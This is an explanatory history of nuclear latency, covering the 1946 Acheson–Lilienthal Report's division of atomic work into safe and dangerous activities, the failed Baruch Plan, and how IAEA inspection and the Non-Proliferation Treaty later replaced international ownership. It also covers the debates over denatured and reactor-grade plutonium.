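# Nuclear latency and the 1946 line between safe and dangerous atomic activities

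## How atomic energy and atomic weapons share their materials

Nuclear latency is a state's technical capacity to make nuclear weapons fairly quickly, whether or not its government intends to. Much of that capacity comes from plants and skills that also serve power stations, hospitals and laboratories, so people have asked since the first bombs were built which nuclear work a country can safely do at home. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, gave an early and unusually careful answer in March 1946. It sorted atomic activities into safe ones, open to nations and private firms, and dangerous ones, which it proposed to reserve to an international authority. Governments never created the authority. Over the following decades several states built a bomb, or came close to one, using research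 reactors, power programs and enrichment know-how. People who now draft rules for artificial intelligence similarly want to name some kinds of work as safe and leave them alone.

Reactors and bombs rely on the same physical process, a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, releasing a large amount of energy and more neutrons, which can then split other nuclei. A reactor releases this energy slowly to generate electricity, while a bomb releases it all at once, according to *Nuclear 101*, an introductory course from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

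Very few materials can keep such a reaction going. Uranium is the only one that occurs in nature in any quantity, and thorium, another heavy metal, is useful only after uranium has started the process. Barnard and colleagues thought this fact decisive for policy because it meant that the problem of control had limits. A high official was rumored at the time to have predicted that people would soon extract atomic energy from common materials such as clay. If that had been true, no system of control could have covered every source.

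### Two routes to fissile material

Natural uranium cannot fuel a bomb. It is a mixture of isotopes, varieties of an element whose atoms differ only in their number of neutrons. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), it is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, and 99.3 percent uranium-238. A weapon needs fissile material, which here means plutonium or uranium with a high enough proportion of uranium-235 to sustain a bomb's chain reaction. (Physicists use the term more broadly, for any material that slow neutrons can split and that can sustain a chain reaction.) Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so neither material can be mined. A state has to make fissile material or get it from someone who has.

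The first route is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. It is difficult and expensive because uranium's isotopes are nearly identical in their chemical and physical properties. It is also a routine part of civilian nuclear power, since most power reactors need fuel with somewhat more uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, though typically less than 5 percent. Some research reactors run on fuel with 20 percent, and weapons typically use the same material enriched to about 90 percent. These figures come from *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The briefing also notes that the same centrifuges, the spinning machines in most modern enrichment plants, can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material. Enriching uranium from 20 percent to weapons grade takes relatively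 little extra effort.

By convention, specialists call uranium enriched below 20 percent "low-enriched" and uranium at or above that level "highly enriched", and they commonly treat low-enriched uranium as useless for weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, disputes this for the upper end of the low-enriched range, which several proposed reactor designs would use as fuel. It cites independent analysis that such material can be used in a weapon, though in larger amounts.

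The second route uses a reactor, where some of the uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste, until someone separates it chemically, a process called reprocessing. Reprocessing is easier than enrichment in one respect, because it separates different elements instead of nearly identical isotopes, but the radiation means that workers have to do it remotely, behind heavy shielding.

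Reactors and reprocessing also have real civilian uses. Reactors generate electricity and supply radiation for research, and the plutonium from reprocessing can go back into reactors as fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists concludes that plutonium of every composition needs rigorous guarding. It says the common claim that plutonium from ordinary power reactors makes poor weapons material, because it contains too much of an unwanted isotope, is misleading.

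In 1946 the civilian benefits of atomic energy lay mostly in the future, and not all scientists expected the main one to be electricity. Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer, four leading physicists of the wartime bomb project, had advised the government that atomic energy would probably be worth more as a research tool than as a source of power. They hoped radioactive materials would be useful in biology and medicine, perhaps for treating cancer. Barnard and colleagues drew on this advice when they rejected a serious proposal to outlaw all further work in the field.

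The two uses overlap widely but not completely. Mining, enrichment, reactors and reprocessing can all serve either purpose. NTI singles out enrichment and reprocessing as the two most sensitive steps because their output can be fissile material itself. A country that buys reactor fuel abroad and does not reprocess its used fuel can generate nuclear electricity without carrying out either step. Work on the explosive device has little to do with electricity. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the development of atomic energy for peace and for bombs was "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", a wording that allows for exceptions.

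### Material, design and decision

Fissile material is the main hurdle to a nuclear weapon, but a state also needs a workable design and the skill to turn the material into a device, which specialists call weaponization. Its leaders must then decide to build one. Material, weaponization and the decision can come in any order, and a country can have one for decades without the others.

American estimates for Iran show that a country can be close to having the material for a nuclear weapon while being much further from a finished weapon and not having decided to build one. According to the Congressional Research Service, a State Department official judged in March 2022 that Iran would need as little as one week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The department told the Service in April 2022 that the remaining steps, known as weaponization, would take Iran about a year.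 A public US intelligence assessment of 2025 held that Iran was not building a weapon and that its Supreme Leader had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. Both time estimates predate the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025 and February 2026, whose effect on Iran's capacity is unclear.

The evidence gets weaker along the same sequence. Making fissile material takes large plants and measurable quantities of uranium, and inspectors can count both. Design work can go on in ordinary-looking offices and workshops, and the decision to build a weapon may leave no physical trace. In 2024 U.S. intelligence agencies stated that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device. Later assessments omit that statement, and the Congressional Research Service says Iran may now be working on the technologies it lacked. Claims that a country is "weeks from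 the bomb" usually refer only to the fissile material.

### From the Lilienthal board to the Baruch Plan

The American government committed itself to international control of atomic energy before it knew how to achieve it. On 15 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that the new weapons brought unprecedented destruction, that no adequate military defense against them existed, and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official history of the talks, records that the Soviet side put the subject last on a long agenda and accepted the American proposal with one change, which made the commission answerable on security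 matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

On 7 January 1946 James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this Government". Its other members had run or overseen much of the wartime effort: the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the bomb project, and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. At their first meeting, on 14 January, they decided that nobody could study controls without a plan for what was to be controlled, and that they needed people who could work on such a plan nearly full time.

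They appointed those people on 23 January, a day before the UN General Assembly created its Atomic Energy Commission. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity, led the group. The other members were Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Thomas, a vice president of the chemical firm Monsanto; Harry Winne, head of engineering policy at General Electric; and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory and provided the expertise in physics. Three of the five were company executives, which may help explain why their plan reads in places like the prospectus of a large public enterprise.

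The board worked for more than seven weeks and visited Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its members at first expected only to list alternatives. Like almost everyone else, they began with the idea that nations would run their own atomic industries, promise not to make bombs, and be checked by inspectors. They came to think inspection was hopeless as the sole safeguard. If a nation may lawfully run a plant whose product can go into a power station or a bomb, inspectors have to judge the nation's intentions, and its rivals will suspect the worst whatever the inspectors find. Barnard and colleagues proposed instead an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants for the whole world, leaving the safe work to nations and firms. Acheson's committee forwarded the report on 17 March, and the government published it on 28 March, according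 to the date in the Department of State's press notice, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

In their covering letter, Acheson and his colleagues addressed the worry that any negotiation would mean telling other countries things they did not know. They estimated that a nation with the industry, scientists and raw materials to arm itself within five years might save as much as one year by learning the facts needed to explain the plan, but would still need the other four years for building.

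President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to presidents, to present the American position. Baruch disliked inheriting someone else's plan and haggled for some months before adopting most of it. His main change was to enforcement, which the board and Acheson's committee had deliberately left open to avoid signaling mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, demanded swift and certain penalties for violators and insisted that no great power could use its veto to escape them. In support, he told the delegates that another country would need several years to produce a bomb from scratch, but one that seized an international plant on its soil might do it in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only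 after the system of control was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with a treaty to ban the weapons first and talks on how to enforce it afterward. He also refused any limit on the veto. The Department of Energy describes the next six months as a debate in name only. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which is based on Stalin's papers, qualifies that description slightly. In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. The concession was probably tactical, since Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945 to build a bomb. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the program used secrets that spies had taken from Los Alamos. Forty years later Gromyko said he was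 certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

The UN commission voted on 30 December 1946, or a day later according to the Department of Energy. Kihss (1946), in *1946*, a reprint of his *New York Herald Tribune* dispatch, reported ten votes for the American principles and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and called the day a triumph for the American plan. By then Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, but he would not accept punishment without a veto. The report went next to the Security Council, where his government could block it. The council asked for a second report in March 1947, but the plan had already failed. The American and Soviet governments had disagreed over sanctions and over who should disarm first, and neither would go without the bomb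 in the meantime. Nobody ever tested the board's division between safe and dangerous work under the authority it presupposed.

Later institutions required less of states. In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 to promote that use and check that nobody diverted the technology to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It divides its members into five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and all others, which promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept the agency's inspection of their nuclear material.

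## What the 1946 report called safe and dangerous

The board had decided that an international authority should own the dangerous parts of atomic energy, but it still had to decide how much of the field was dangerous. Barnard and colleagues thought a monopoly over everything atomic would be hard to live under. It would upset industrial practice in the United States, encourage bureaucracy, and bring back, in a milder form, the suspicion and deceit they expected from national plants under inspection. If people resented the monopoly, the plan might in time lose support. They therefore looked for work that the authority could leave to nations, universities and firms, and found that this included some of the most promising work in medicine and research. Open competition in this work would also keep the authority's experts in touch with outside scientists.

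### Two tests and a rule of thumb

The board called an activity safe if, with minimal supervision, it was "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", whatever its operators intended. Applying this test required knowing only what a plant's equipment and material could do. That mattered because the board had given up on using inspectors to judge national intentions.

The 1946 report called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of the three problems of making a weapon: obtaining raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and quantity, and turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining was therefore dangerous even though a miner would still need factories and an ordnance works to make a bomb, and so was a weapons workshop, even if somebody else controlled the fissile material.

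The board also considered a plant dangerous if "subtle alterations" would let it solve one of the main problems of making atomic weapons. Under this wording, a reactor that makes no weapons material today is dangerous if fairly minor changes in its operation would let it start making some.

Some work fits neither definition because it could contribute to a weapon, but only slowly and with much further effort, and it solves none of the three problems. The board conceded that its distinction could be useful "without being completely sharp or fixed for all time". For plants that handle fissile material, it offered a working rule based on the amount of material and its quality for bombs. Quality depends on whether someone has "denatured" the material, which means spoiling it for weapons but leaving it usable as reactor fuel.

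| | Too little for a bomb | Enough for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **Denatured** | Safe | Possibly safe, with some supervision |
| **Not denatured** | Possibly safe, with some supervision | Dangerous |

The rule had a proviso that a plant that otherwise counted as safe kept that status only if it did not itself make large quantities of suitable material. The board also treated material that was "not necessarily denatured" as not denatured, so an operator could not claim that a plant was safe if its product was harmless only some of the time.

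### What nations could do for themselves

The clearest example of a safe activity was the use of tracers, small amounts of radioactive material that a doctor or engineer can follow through a body or a machine. The board saw no reason to limit this work for safety reasons.

It also accepted small research reactors that ran on denatured fuel at low power. Such a reactor would hold too little fuel, of too poor a quality, to be useful for bombs, and it would produce too little new fissile material. Even pooling the fuel from many of them would not be a practical way to make a weapon. The board expected these reactors to be very useful for making radioactive materials too short-lived to ship from a distant plant, supplying neutrons for physics, chemistry and biology, and exposing chemical and living systems to intense radiation.

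Under the report's licensing plan, a nation would submit its reactor design to the authority, which would approve it, limit the reactor's power and lease the fuel. According to the report, a country could run a dozen or more such reactors without real danger. The authority's scientists would visit from time to time, both to do research and to inspect.

The board considered power reactors "more marginal". It had in mind plants of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts that burned denatured uranium-235 or plutonium and contained no additional uranium or thorium. It said such a plant would use up fissile material without making more. The obvious way to cheat was to add uranium or thorium, so the design was to leave no place for either, and the authority might require fixed structural parts of iron or lead. The authority's engineers would visit often, mainly to give technical help, and the board thought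 they would learn more than formal inspectors could.

If a government took the fuel anyway, it would have to shut down the reactor, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturant from the fuel, and set up weapons plants. Other countries would probably notice. The board estimated that "some two or three years" might pass before the fuel from one reactor could be used for a small number of weapons. It gave no calculation for this figure, and it said elsewhere that it had left some of the facts it relied on out of the report because of secrecy.

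This is a looser idea of safety than the one in the definition, since a plant whose fuel could become a few bombs in three years is physically capable of contributing to weapons. The board accepted it because diversion would be slow and conspicuous. *Early International Nuclear Controls* (Sokolski, 2025), a set of lecture slides, quotes a later passage from the same report, in which the board expected that a nation that seized the authority's own dangerous plants would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to influence a war. The first estimate concerns a few bombs and the second a militarily important number, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that calling a power reactor "safe" meant perhaps one or two extra years of warning.

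### What only the authority could do

The board reserved four kinds of work for the authority:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enrichment "by any methods now known to us"
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that separate it
- research and development on atomic explosives

The board reserved dangerous plants for the authority even when they had a real civilian purpose. These included plutonium reactors, which the board knew could also generate power.

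Motive did not matter for the dangerous activities either, but for a different reason. A safe plant could not do much harm whatever its operators intended, while a dangerous activity would be illegal for anyone but the authority. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a "red light", and nobody has to wait and see where the ore goes. The board observed that discovering an operation that should not exist is far easier than determining whether a lawful one is being run unlawfully.

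The board qualified two of the entries. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power, which would make similar plants hard to hide. The board thought this would quite probably always be true, but added that it was "not a law of nature", and the centrifuge later justified that caution. Nations were barred from explosives research, but the authority would carry it out, because the board believed that only the best-informed organization in the field could tell where the line between safe and dangerous work should run.

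The safe list also depended on the dangerous one, because no installation on the safe list could produce the fuel that safe reactors needed. Somebody had to mine uranium, enrich it or turn it into plutonium, and denature the product. The board estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so the authority would have to run about half of any large atomic power industry. It would also keep ownership of the fuel it leased out. The board stated that nobody could devise a complete atomic energy program that was safe whatever its operators wanted. The other half could be safe in that sense only after an international body had taken on the dangerous half.

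Quoting the list by itself leaves out this condition and the authority on which the arrangement depended. A country that built the reactors on the safe list but mined, enriched or reprocessed its own material would have been doing dangerous work by the board's standard.

### Denaturing and the correction of April 1946

A producer denatures fissile material by mixing in another isotope of the same element, which ordinary chemistry cannot remove. The board could not explain the details because they were secret, and readers expected too much of the idea. Time magazine called it the "heart & soul" of the report. On 9 April 1946, twelve days after publication, the Department of State released a clarification by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including the board members Oppenheimer and Thomas. They wrote that a control system based solely on denaturing could not provide adequate safety.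 In some cases a denatured explosive would still work, though much less effectively. Building plants to remove the denaturant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If such plants already existed, the work would take some months. Two months later Baruch told the UN commission that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

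Plutonium caused the larger problem. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of the heavier plutonium isotopes it contains. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), lecture notes from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, identifies these isotopes as the denaturant the board had in mind. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a nuclear explosive made with reactor-grade plutonium but kept this secret until July 1977, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional information concerning underground nuclear weapon test of reactor-grade plutonium*. The department's 1997 assessment, excerpted as *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*, concluded that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon, though some are less convenient and efficient. Alexander DeVolpi partly disagrees,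 arguing that extensively irradiated reactor material is, for practical purposes, demilitarized. But his argument concerns military-quality weapons, whereas the 1946 criterion was whether material could contribute to a weapon at all. By that criterion, the evidence is strong that denatured plutonium is not safe.

### A line that "will not stay fixed"

The board had foreseen this possibility and used denaturing as its own example of why the dividing line needed constant reconsideration, since advances that did not seem impossible in principle might make denatured material usable. The chapter ends by warning that the line "will not stay fixed" and that a control agency unable to re-examine it does not deserve confidence. The line could move in either direction, so the authority might also release work that had turned out to be harmless. Baruch kept this provision in the American proposal to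 the United Nations.

The board regarded some facts as "firm anchor points", above all that nobody could make atomic explosives without uranium. It hoped for arrangements that would remain valid for a decade or two. It expected most surprises to come from clever applications of known physics, which is roughly what happened with plutonium.

The board explained in some detail how the authority would learn when the line needed redrawing. The authority would do its own research, so that it would be the first to know of new dangers. The board said less about who would have the power to move the line. The authority's charter was to define the clearly safe and clearly dangerous areas, but the board admitted that dividing the activities in between would be one of the most difficult problems. It also left open which changes would need the approval of individual nations, which could go to a body such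 as the Security Council, and which the authority could make itself.

The hardest question was how to take an activity classed as safe out of national hands after new discoveries had shown it to be dangerous. The board raised this question but said only that it believed the difficulties were manageable. Leasing would have helped, since an authority that owns the fuel can refuse to supply more of it. But a government that had spent years and a large budget on power stations would have had good reason to fight the new classification.

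### Two hard cases

The 1946 criteria classify some common reactor designs differently than many people would, since they would expect a research reactor to be safe and a power station to be doubtful.

Under the 1946 criteria, a large research reactor fueled with natural uranium belongs with the plutonium reactors on the dangerous list, whatever experiments its owners carry out. Its fuel cannot go into a bomb as it stands, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center counts natural uranium among the denatured materials. But the fuel is nearly all uranium-238, which turns into plutonium in a reactor. At high power the reactor makes plutonium in quantity, so it fails the proviso that a safe plant must not produce large amounts of suitable material. Its fuel supply would also have broken the rules, because no nation was to mine or own uranium. CIRUS, which supplied plutonium for India's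 1974 test, was a reactor of this kind.

The board did not say how large a reactor could safely be, referring only to "a prescribed power level". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later adopted a number, though for a slightly different purpose. The agency measures risk in "significant quantities". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* quotes the definition of one such quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium. It cites studies showing that a research reactor below about 25 megawatts of heat cannot make that much in a year, and it applies additional safeguards to reactors above that power.

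This threshold is more generous than the board's. Depending on its design, a reactor just under 25 megawatts might produce close to one significant quantity of plutonium a year, and a dozen such reactors could produce close to twelve. The board intended its small reactors to pose no real danger even in those numbers. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center estimates that one of them might need ten years or more to yield enough plutonium for a single weapon. Today's inspectors also do not judge reactors by size alone. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States (PNNL 2016) noted that the agency inspected some reactors below 25 megawatts less than once a year, and it cited past cases of misuse that inspectors had discovered long afterwards.

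Judged only by its fresh fuel, an ordinary modern power station fits the board's marginal safe case. It runs on low-enriched uranium, which is effectively denatured uranium. The Union of Concerned Scientists confirms that fuel at the usual enrichment cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction.

The board's safe power reactor was supposed to consume fissile material without making any. A modern reactor does not meet that condition, because its fuel is mostly uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium as the reactor runs. The board's own description was already shaky on this point, because denaturing uranium-235 means diluting it with another uranium isotope, and the plentiful one is uranium-238. Forbidding "additional" uranium would not have removed the uranium-238 already in the fuel.

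The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center believes the board first classed power reactors as safe because it considered their plutonium denatured, since the fuel stays in the reactor for a long time. But the operator decides how long the fuel stays in. Plutonium whose composition depends on an operating schedule is "not necessarily denatured", and changing the schedule is close to what the board meant by a subtle alteration. On a strict reading, a power plant was therefore dangerous by the criteria of March 1946, even before anyone had tested reactor-grade plutonium. Sokolski's slides make the same point with the words "on 2nd thought, not so safe" under a picture of a power plant in Tennessee.

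A softer reading is possible and probably best fits how such plants work today. The plutonium in used fuel is out of reach without reprocessing, which the board had reserved for the authority. Suppose a country buys its fuel abroad, sends the used fuel back and has neither an enrichment nor a reprocessing plant. If its government wanted weapons, it would still have to build a plant before it could use the material. The board relied on this kind of delay when it accepted power reactors. Once the country owns a reprocessing plant, most of that delay is gone, even if the power station is unchanged.

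## How inspection replaced the 1946 line

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country may own reprocessing plants, which the 1946 board would have kept out of national hands, and enrichment plants, as long as the government declares them, uses them for peaceful purposes and lets inspectors in. The board had considered a similar arrangement and rejected it. It called work safe if the work could not contribute to weapons, whatever the operators wanted. The nearest equivalent under the treaty is work that a government has declared peaceful and opened to inspection, so a plant that the board would not have called safe can easily meet the treaty's standard.

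### The case against inspecting national plants

In the text that the Department of State published, the board argued that civilian and military atomic work used mostly the same plants and materials, so a promise not to make bombs depended on the good faith of the government that gave it. Rivals would doubt the promise all the more because a country could prepare atomic bombs in secret and use them without warning. Some form of enforcement was therefore necessary, and inspection was the obvious candidate.

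The board then concluded that inspectors would have to watch every stage of every route from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also need to know as much about each plant as its operators did. An agency that only inspected would fall behind, since its staff could not look for a process they had never heard of, and an operator who meant to cheat would not tell them about it.

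The board worried even more about the human problems of inspection than the technical ones. It doubted that first-rate scientists and engineers would choose careers in auditing and looking for signs of bad faith. It cited an estimate that one nationally owned enrichment plant of the American type would need 300 inspectors for any real hope of catching diversion. These foreign inspectors would question employees of every rank, see industrial secrets, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. The board thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else. It also expected that sooner or later somebody would bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it, and that the incident would become a quarrel between governments.

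The last premise concerned rivalry. Rich uranium deposits lie in relatively few places, and the Department of State text warned that competition for them could create intolerable tensions. Even a government that had signed the treaty honestly would have a strong motive to cheat if it suspected its neighbor of cheating. The board concluded unanimously that agreements enforced only by inspection and similar police methods offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare", but it still called inspection a vital part of any system. It proposed taking the dangerous plants out of national hands first, so that the inspectors' job would be manageable.

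### What governments would accept

The main argument against the board is that governments would not hand over their mines and plants, so the choice was between inspection and no control. The Soviet response to the Baruch Plan supports this. Moscow never agreed to international ownership, but it did shift its position on inspection. Physics Today's *Atomic Energy and Foreign Policy* described a speech in which the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky appeared to accept inspection at any time and place, free of the veto. The board itself left safe work to nations partly because a complete international monopoly might have made agreement impossible, and its critics apply the same reasoning to the dangerous work.

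This reply explains why governments settled for inspection, but it does not answer the board's objection, because even the best available system may give too little warning.

Some of the board's predictions were too gloomy. The IAEA found willing inspectors, and most governments let them in. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* indicates how far the practice has spread. But the agency's safeguards consist mainly of accounting for nuclear material and checking the accounts on site. This is a narrower task than questioning staff and following scientists from job to job, so governments probably found it easier to accept.

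### Atoms for Peace and the Geneva conference

President Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace*, told the UN General Assembly that knowledge of how to make atomic weapons would eventually spread to other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed that the leading atomic powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. One advantage of the plan, he said, was that governments could start it without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection.

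The 1946 board had worried about the same suspicions and had recommended international ownership to address them. The agency Eisenhower proposed would own only what governments chose to donate. Nations would keep their mines and reactors, and those without any would get help starting nuclear programs. The IAEA never became the large fuel bank he described, and inspection became one of its main jobs after all.

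Nuclear knowledge spread faster than nuclear material. From 8 to 25 August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. According to the IAEA's *The Geneva Conference*, 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers, and 1,428 participants attended sessions on reactor design, uranium prospecting and nuclear chemistry, among other subjects. According to a newspaper report from that month, *Industrial Use of Atom*, the United States contributed a set of volumes for the representatives of 72 nations, with details of six types of reactor, and the first price list for enriched uranium. The IAEA's summary of the sessions mentions neither enrichment nor weapons, so a later IAEA history overstates how much was disclosed when it claims that by the end of the conference almost all the secrets of nuclear technology "had been laid bare".

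Generosity was only part of the motive. Krige argues in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* that scientists and policymakers valued the peaceful atom as a way to win "hearts and minds" early in the Cold War.

Some American officials saw the danger quickly. In October 1955, six weeks after the conference closed, *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (Farley, 1955) summarized a draft paper by Harold Knapp of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Knapp thought the main threat from Atoms for Peace would come from the spread of reactors and reprocessing, more than from any uranium the United States might supply. Reprocessing was on the board's dangerous list, but he thought a reasonably advanced industrial country could now learn from the open literature how to build a plant. He considered the threat of a weapons capability "not remote" in countries such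 as the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina. The memorandum does not mention the August conference, so it cannot show how much of that literature came from there. It also reports that Baruch had complained to the Secretary of State that the control of peacetime uses seemed to have dropped out of active consideration.

### From single plants to whole countries

The first IAEA safeguards, from 1961, covered items that a government and the agency had agreed to list, such as a reactor, a shipment of fuel or a piece of equipment. Inspectors checked that nobody used these for weapons or any other military purpose. The agency had no right to inspect anything else, so a country could run a second plant with its own equipment and material without inspection.

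India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this kind. The IAEA concluded that the safeguarded items in all three remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and most experts believe Israel has them too. The agency's conclusion may well be correct, but it covers only the plants and material listed under these agreements.

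The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed this gap for the states that joined it without nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, this includes material a government has failed to declare, although inspectors concentrated on declared plants before the reforms of the 1990s. The article also forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards.

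Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided a state keeps its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members also agree to help one another with equipment, materials and information. The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have argued ever since about whether the right covers them. It also sets no limit on how much fissile material a country may hold. A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice, as North Korea later claimed to do.

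Two exceptions show how far the rules had moved from those of 1946. The standard safeguards procedures do not apply to uranium during mining or milling, although many states have since agreed to report on their mines. Mining, which the board had put on its dangerous list, became an ordinary national industry. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine reactor fuel. It must first make an arrangement with the agency and promise not to use the material for explosives.

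### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how quickly they must notice the loss. For the amount they use the significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb with an allowance for losses in processing. For the speed they use "conversion time", the time needed to turn a given material into metal parts for a weapon. The agency gives these figures:

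| Form of the material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in unused fuel or as pure compounds | same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | same | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

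"Timely detection" means discovering that a state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material before it could turn that material into a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA may allow longer in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

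The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They apply to a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs, so an unprepared state would take longer. They also leave out the time for transport and final assembly.

The board's criteria for a good plan, as listed in the Department of State text, included danger signals early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. With used fuel, a few months' warning might be enough. With separated plutonium, inspectors could meet the agency's standard perfectly and still leave other governments only days to confirm the finding and agree on a response. The board had expected the fuel in its safe power reactors to allow a delay of two or three years.

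West Germany shows how a state could hold such material legally. In a 1976 essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter reported that the United States exported 349 kilograms of separated plutonium to West Germany for research between mid-1968 and the spring of 1976. That was more than forty times the agency's significant quantity. When West Germany joined the treaty in 1975 as a state without nuclear weapons, it had to put its plutonium under safeguards but did not have to give any of it up.

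The agency defines diversion in such states as removing material from peaceful activities for use in explosives or for unknown purposes. Plutonium that stays in a declared laboratory has not been removed, so inspectors who found all of it in place would correctly report no diversion. Under the board's working rule, the same stock was dangerous because it was more than enough for a bomb and had not been denatured, and only the international authority could have held it.

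### Wohlstetter's objection and the answers to it

In "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules", Wohlstetter argued that fissile material was the hard part of making a bomb. The agreements under which countries shared nuclear technology let a government collect separated plutonium as fuel, and did not stop it from working on the other parts of a bomb at the same time. He warned that within about ten years, many countries could be within hours of a bomb without having diverted anything. A state without weapons could already lawfully come closer to exploding a plutonium bomb than the United States had been in the spring of 1947, when it had no trained team to assemble one.

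He also pointed out that such a government could build up its civilian program in good faith and decide about weapons later. He thought that since the Baruch Plan failed, the United States had come to rely on the same scheme that the 1946 board had considered unworkable.

Officials and people in the nuclear industry had several answers, which the essay gives partly in an opponent's words. One was that plutonium from power reactors made poor weapons. The American test of 1962, which the government disclosed a few months after the essay appeared, undercut this answer. Another was that a government seeking bombs would find it cheaper to build a reactor for that purpose. Wohlstetter replied that a country that had already paid for a power station could get plutonium from it for little extra money, and without the political difficulties of an openly military project.

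The industry also held that the world would run short of uranium unless it recycled plutonium. Wohlstetter thought this rested on inflated forecasts. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission had expected the United States to have 300 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985, but by 1976 another federal agency expected at most 145. He calculated that even free reprocessing would change the delivered price of nuclear electricity by only 1 or 2 percent.

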